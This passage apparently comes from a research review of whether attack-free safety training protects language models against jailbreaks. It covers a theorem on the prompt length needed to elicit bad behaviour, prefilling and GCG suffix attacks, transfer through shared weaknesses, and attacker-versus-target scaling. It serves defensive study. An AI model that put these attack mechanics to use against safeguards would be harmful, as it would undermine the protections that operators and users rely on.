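UDASA, Staged-Competence and SIRL use no attacks in training, so any protection they give against the strongest attack is a by-product. A theorem about long prompts gives some reason to doubt that this protection can be strong. However, many attacks may depend on the same few weaknesses, and better general training might remove them.

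### A theorem about long prompts

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved under certain assumptions the kind of result that Vassilev and colleagues cite, that some prompt will bring out any harmful tendency a model keeps. They treat the model's text as a mixture of two sources,

P = α · P₋ + (1 − α) · P₊

where P₋ behaves badly, P₊ behaves well, and α is the weight of the bad source before the model has read any prompt. Every sentence has a score from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). The theorem assumes that:

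- α is greater than zero.
- P₋ stays bad. Whatever the prompt, its average score is at most γ, a negative number.
- The sources stay distinguishable. In text written by P₋, the log probability of the next sentence is on average more than β higher under P₋ than under P₊, however long the text already is.

Then, for any small ε, there is a prompt that lowers the whole model's average score below γ + ε. The prompt needs a length of

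(1/β) · (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

sentences, with natural logarithms. The proof relies on the way a prompt changes the weights of the two sources. After the model has read a prompt s, the odds that it continues from the bad source are

[α / (1 − α)] · P₋(s) / P₊(s)

If the prompt is sampled from P₋, each sentence raises the logarithm of these odds by at least β on average. With β = 5, that typically multiplies the odds by about 148 per sentence. Three sentences multiply them by about three million, which raises starting odds of one in a million to about three to one.

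The table gives the guaranteed prompt length in sentences for ε = 0.1.

| α | β = 5 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a thousand | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| 1 in a million | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 1 in a billion | 4.9 | 2.4 |
| 1 in a trillion | 6.3 | 3.1 |

With β = 5, making the bad source a thousand times less likely adds only 1.4 sentences. Wolf and colleagues estimated log(1/α) at 18 to 30 and β at 5 to 20 for Llama models, so the table's invented values are not extreme.

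The table also shows how training could backfire. If training lowered α from one in a million to one in a billion but raised β from 5 to 10, the guaranteed length would fall from 3.5 sentences to 2.4. Wolf and colleagues estimated a β about five times higher for a chat model than for the pretrained model it came from. They conjecture that human-feedback training may make bad behaviour both rarer and easier to trigger. DPO also pushes the probabilities of good and bad answers apart, so UDASA could have a similar effect, though nobody appears to have measured it.

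The theorem also applies when a system samples n answers and returns the best one. The length of attack prompt that guarantees a bad answer then grows by log(n)/β, which is 1.2 sentences for 500 answers and β = 5, even if the judge scores every answer correctly. RAIN chooses piece by piece, so this version of the theorem does not strictly cover it.

### What the theorem leaves open

The proof builds the prompt by sampling it from P₋, which an attacker can't do, because nobody knows how to extract P₋ from a real model. The theorem therefore gives no estimate of how much computation an attacker would need to find a working jailbreak. As a stand-in for P₋, Wolf and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 13B Chat to show a bad behaviour. They fed its text to the original model, which began to behave badly after a few sentences. The behaviours they tested concerned agreeableness and hostility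 to immigration, not help with crimes.

Long prompts have jailbroken leading models in practice. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work that filled prompts with examples of bad behaviour and succeeded more often when the prompts were longer. This fits the theorem's mechanism but does not confirm its formula for prompt length.

The assumptions can also fail. α can be zero even though a language model gives nearly every text some probability, because the theorem requires a source that stays bad sentence after sentence. Suppose a model had at least a 90% chance of writing a safe sentence next, whatever text came before. The chance of n harmful sentences in a row would be at most 0.1ⁿ, which eventually drops below any fixed α above zero, so no source with a fixed weight could stay bad. No prompt could raise the chance of a harmful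 next sentence above 10%.

Nobody has shown that a real model has such a floor, but the example suggests what training would have to achieve. A model with shallow alignment tends to keep complying once it starts, which is close to what the theorem assumes. The backtracking models learned to abandon a harmful answer partway through, and Staged-Competence made harmful text less likely well beyond the opening. Both changes are steps toward what is needed, but neither method provides a guarantee that holds for every possible prompt.

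The theorem applies equally to models trained on attacks, because its formula depends on α and β, not on the training that produced them. It therefore casts doubt on whether any training method can make a model prompt-proof by making bad behaviour rare without eliminating it. It does not favour adversarial training over self-alignment.

### The argument from shared weaknesses

Training without attacks might protect against the worst case because many attacks may exploit the same weakness. Suffixes optimised on one model often work on others, and *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) attributes this transfer to similarities in how models represent text internally. Shallow alignment explains why both prefilling and GCG work. If training removed that weakness, both attacks should become harder, even though the developer had used neither in training.

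But not all attacks depend on this weakness. Making refusals extend further into an answer wouldn't stop the disguised educational questions in OpenAI's reasoning experiments, because those questions don't trigger a refusal in the first place. Removing a shared weakness protects, at best, against the attacks that rely on it.

The argument also depends on whether general training can remove the weakness. The best evidence that it can comes from Staged-Competence and backtracking, which sharply reduced the success of prefilling without using attacks in training. There is no such evidence for UDASA, and DPO made Tulu 3 easier to attack. Whether the training helps seems to depend on the data and on what the model learns to do once a response has started badly.

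A method that never trains on attacks can't overfit to them, which Howe and colleagues show is a real problem for adversarial training. They trained text classifiers against GCG suffixes, generating 200 new attacked examples in each round. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%. The protection carried over to BEAST, a weaker attack that also adds a suffix. When they inserted the attack text near the end of the input instead of after it, large models kept most of their protection, while small ones gained it slowly or stopped improving. When they put the attack text at the beginning, no model was reliably protected. They ran this last test only once per model, but it suggests that the classifiers had partly overfitted to the attack's position.

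Training without attacks keeps a model from overfitting to them, but that does not by itself make the model robust. An ordinary model with no safety training hasn't overfitted to any attack either, and it is easy to break. Self-alignment can also overfit to other things, such as the preferences of its automatic judges or the style of its training answers. If its protection were independent of particular attacks, we would expect similar gains against all of them, but the gains from Staged-Competence varied widely from one attack to another.

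### What happened with image classifiers

Several years earlier, researchers with a similar hope tested whether image classifiers would be harder to fool if they learned more about the structure of images. They used self-supervised learning, which trains a model on tasks that need no human labels, such as predicting how far a picture has been rotated.

*Using Self-Supervised Learning Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2019) added rotation prediction to a classifier's training. *Adversarial Robustness* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2020) used three self-supervised tasks for pretraining, then fine-tuned on labelled images. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, under a gradient attack that could change each pixel slightly.

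| Study | Ordinary training | Ordinary training with self-supervision | Adversarial training | Adversarial training with self-supervision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | 0.0% | not reported | 44.8% | 50.4% |
| Chen and colleagues | 0.0% | 0.0% | 47.2% | 50.4% to 51.0% |

In experiments by Chen and colleagues, self-supervision alone gave no protection. After ordinary fine-tuning, the attack fooled the classifier on all 10,000 test images, regardless of the pretraining task. Self-supervision added three to six percentage points when combined with adversarial training.

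Hendrycks and colleagues found that rotation prediction on its own did help against disturbances that no attacker had chosen. It raised average accuracy from 72.3% to 76.9% on images with problems such as blur, fog or noise, and reduced errors caused by wrong labels in the training data. A self-alignment method could likewise improve a model's answers to ordinary harmful requests while adding little protection against an optimised attack.

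Chen and colleagues also tried adversarial training during the self-supervised stage, followed by ordinary fine-tuning of the whole network. Accuracy under attack was again zero, so the fine-tuning had removed the protection. A developer who applied self-alignment after adversarial training would need to check for the same effect.

Adding self-supervision to adversarial training can lower accuracy under larger attacks. Kucer, Oyen and Kenyon (2021), in *On visual self-supervision and its effect on model robustness*, trained classifiers against image changes of up to size 0.5, then tested them on smaller and larger ones. Adding a self-supervised task without attacking it during training raised accuracy from 85.5% to 86.7% at size 0.1, but lowered it from 34.1% to 28.8% at size 1.0. When the training attacks also targeted the self-supervised task, accuracy at size 1.0 rose to 36.6%.

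A later study, *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy, 2025), reports more favourable results on average. It compared seven self-supervised models with one trained on labels, using more than thirty attacks on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and concludes that self-supervised models are generally more robust. The best averaged 40.5% accuracy under attack, compared with 34.5% for the model trained on labels, although three of the seven scored below that model. Under several of the strongest attacks, however, every model's accuracy was between 0% and 1.5%. The averages are higher because they include weaker attacks, which an attacker has no reason to use.

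These results give reason to doubt that training without attacks can protect against the worst case, but they are only loosely comparable to self-alignment. Predicting rotations is unrelated to resisting an attacker, whereas some self-alignment data deals directly with harmful requests. An image attacker also succeeds by causing any wrong label, which is easier than getting a detailed harmful answer. Backtracking, which also used no attacks in training, did better than the image results would suggest.

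### More capable models and stronger attackers

General improvement might also protect a model by making it better at recognising an attacker's intent. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, using more than 600 pairs of attacking and target models. They removed the safety training from 22 open models so that these would agree to attack. Each attacker had up to 25 attempts at each of 50 HarmBench requests, using four methods that imitate human testers, including PAIR.

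More capable attackers succeeded more often, and more capable targets resisted better. If a and t are the attacker's and the target's scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, a typical target followed

logit(ASR) = 1.73 · (logit(a) − logit(t)) − 0.79

where logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p)). If both models score 62%, the formula gives an ASR of 31%. If the target's score rises to 80% and the attacker's stays at 62%, the ASR falls to 9%. Once the attacker also reaches 80%, the ASR is back at 31%. Capability therefore protects a model only while it stays ahead of its attackers, and attackers can switch to a newly released model at any time.

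The absolute rates may be somewhat overstated. Panfilov and colleagues scored every attempt with HarmBench's classifier, and in a human audit by Biroli, only 79% of the answers from a small Qwen model that this classifier had flagged as harmful actually were.

All three sizes of Llama 2 and the 8B version of Llama 3 resisted attacks much better than their capability predicted. Panfilov and colleagues suspect that Llama 2's training made it refuse too readily and that Llama 3 8B was trained on attacks. Safety training can therefore matter more than capability, at least against attacks written in ordinary language. Llama 2's advantage did not extend to attacks found by gradient search, as Zou and colleagues showed with their universal suffix.

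These findings seem to conflict with those of Davies, who found that capability had little to do with resistance. The results may differ because Panfilov and colleagues attacked with models that were often weaker than their targets, while Davies's testers were experts attacking whole deployed systems. FAR.AI's leaderboard also shows large differences between flagship models of the same period, which suggests that capability is not enough to make a model resistant.

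Size alone protects even less. Howe and colleagues tested classifiers with between 7.6 million and 11.6 billion parameters, before any adversarial training. On film reviews, GCG's median success rate fell from nearly 100% against the smallest classifier to below 20% against the largest. On spam, increasing the size from 124 million to 6.7 billion parameters made the classifier easier to attack. In a separate test on harmful requests, larger Qwen2.5 chat models were consistently more robust, which Howe and colleagues attribute to the models' safety training.

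They also compared how fast attack and defence improve with more computation. At every model size, when the defender doubled the computation used for adversarial training, the attacker needed less than twice as much computation as before to keep the same success rate. Larger models took more computation to attack for a given amount of adversarial training, so defenders might eventually gain the advantage if the trend continues. No comparable measurement exists for self-alignment, although it would only require attacking the model at several points in its training with increasing amounts of computation.

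### Results that would favour doubt or hope

One way to test the theorem's relevance is to vary the length of the attack prompts. In Wolf and colleagues' model, bad behaviour takes over after about log(1/α)/β sentences. If self-alignment only made the bad source rarer, attackers would need slightly longer prompts but would then succeed as often as before, which would support the case for doubt. If the success rate levelled off well below its original level as prompts grew, the theorem's assumptions would probably not hold for that model, at least for the prompts tested.

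To test the argument from shared weaknesses, researchers would need fresh attacks that work in different ways, such as gradient search, prefilling and rewording by another model. If the training reduced the success rates of all these attacks by similar amounts, that would be good evidence that it had removed a weakness they share. A reduction for GCG alone would not be good evidence of this.

Testing the claim about overfitting requires comparing a self-aligned model with one trained on attacks, using types of attack absent from both models' training. If the attack-trained model were stronger against familiar attacks but weaker against new ones, that would favour training without attacks. If it were stronger against both, the risk of overfitting would be a poor reason to leave attacks out.

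Researchers could also repeat Chen and colleagues' design with language models, comparing self-alignment alone, adversarial training alone, both, and neither. If only the combination produced a gain, that would match the image results and mean that self-alignment can strengthen adversarial training but can't replace it.
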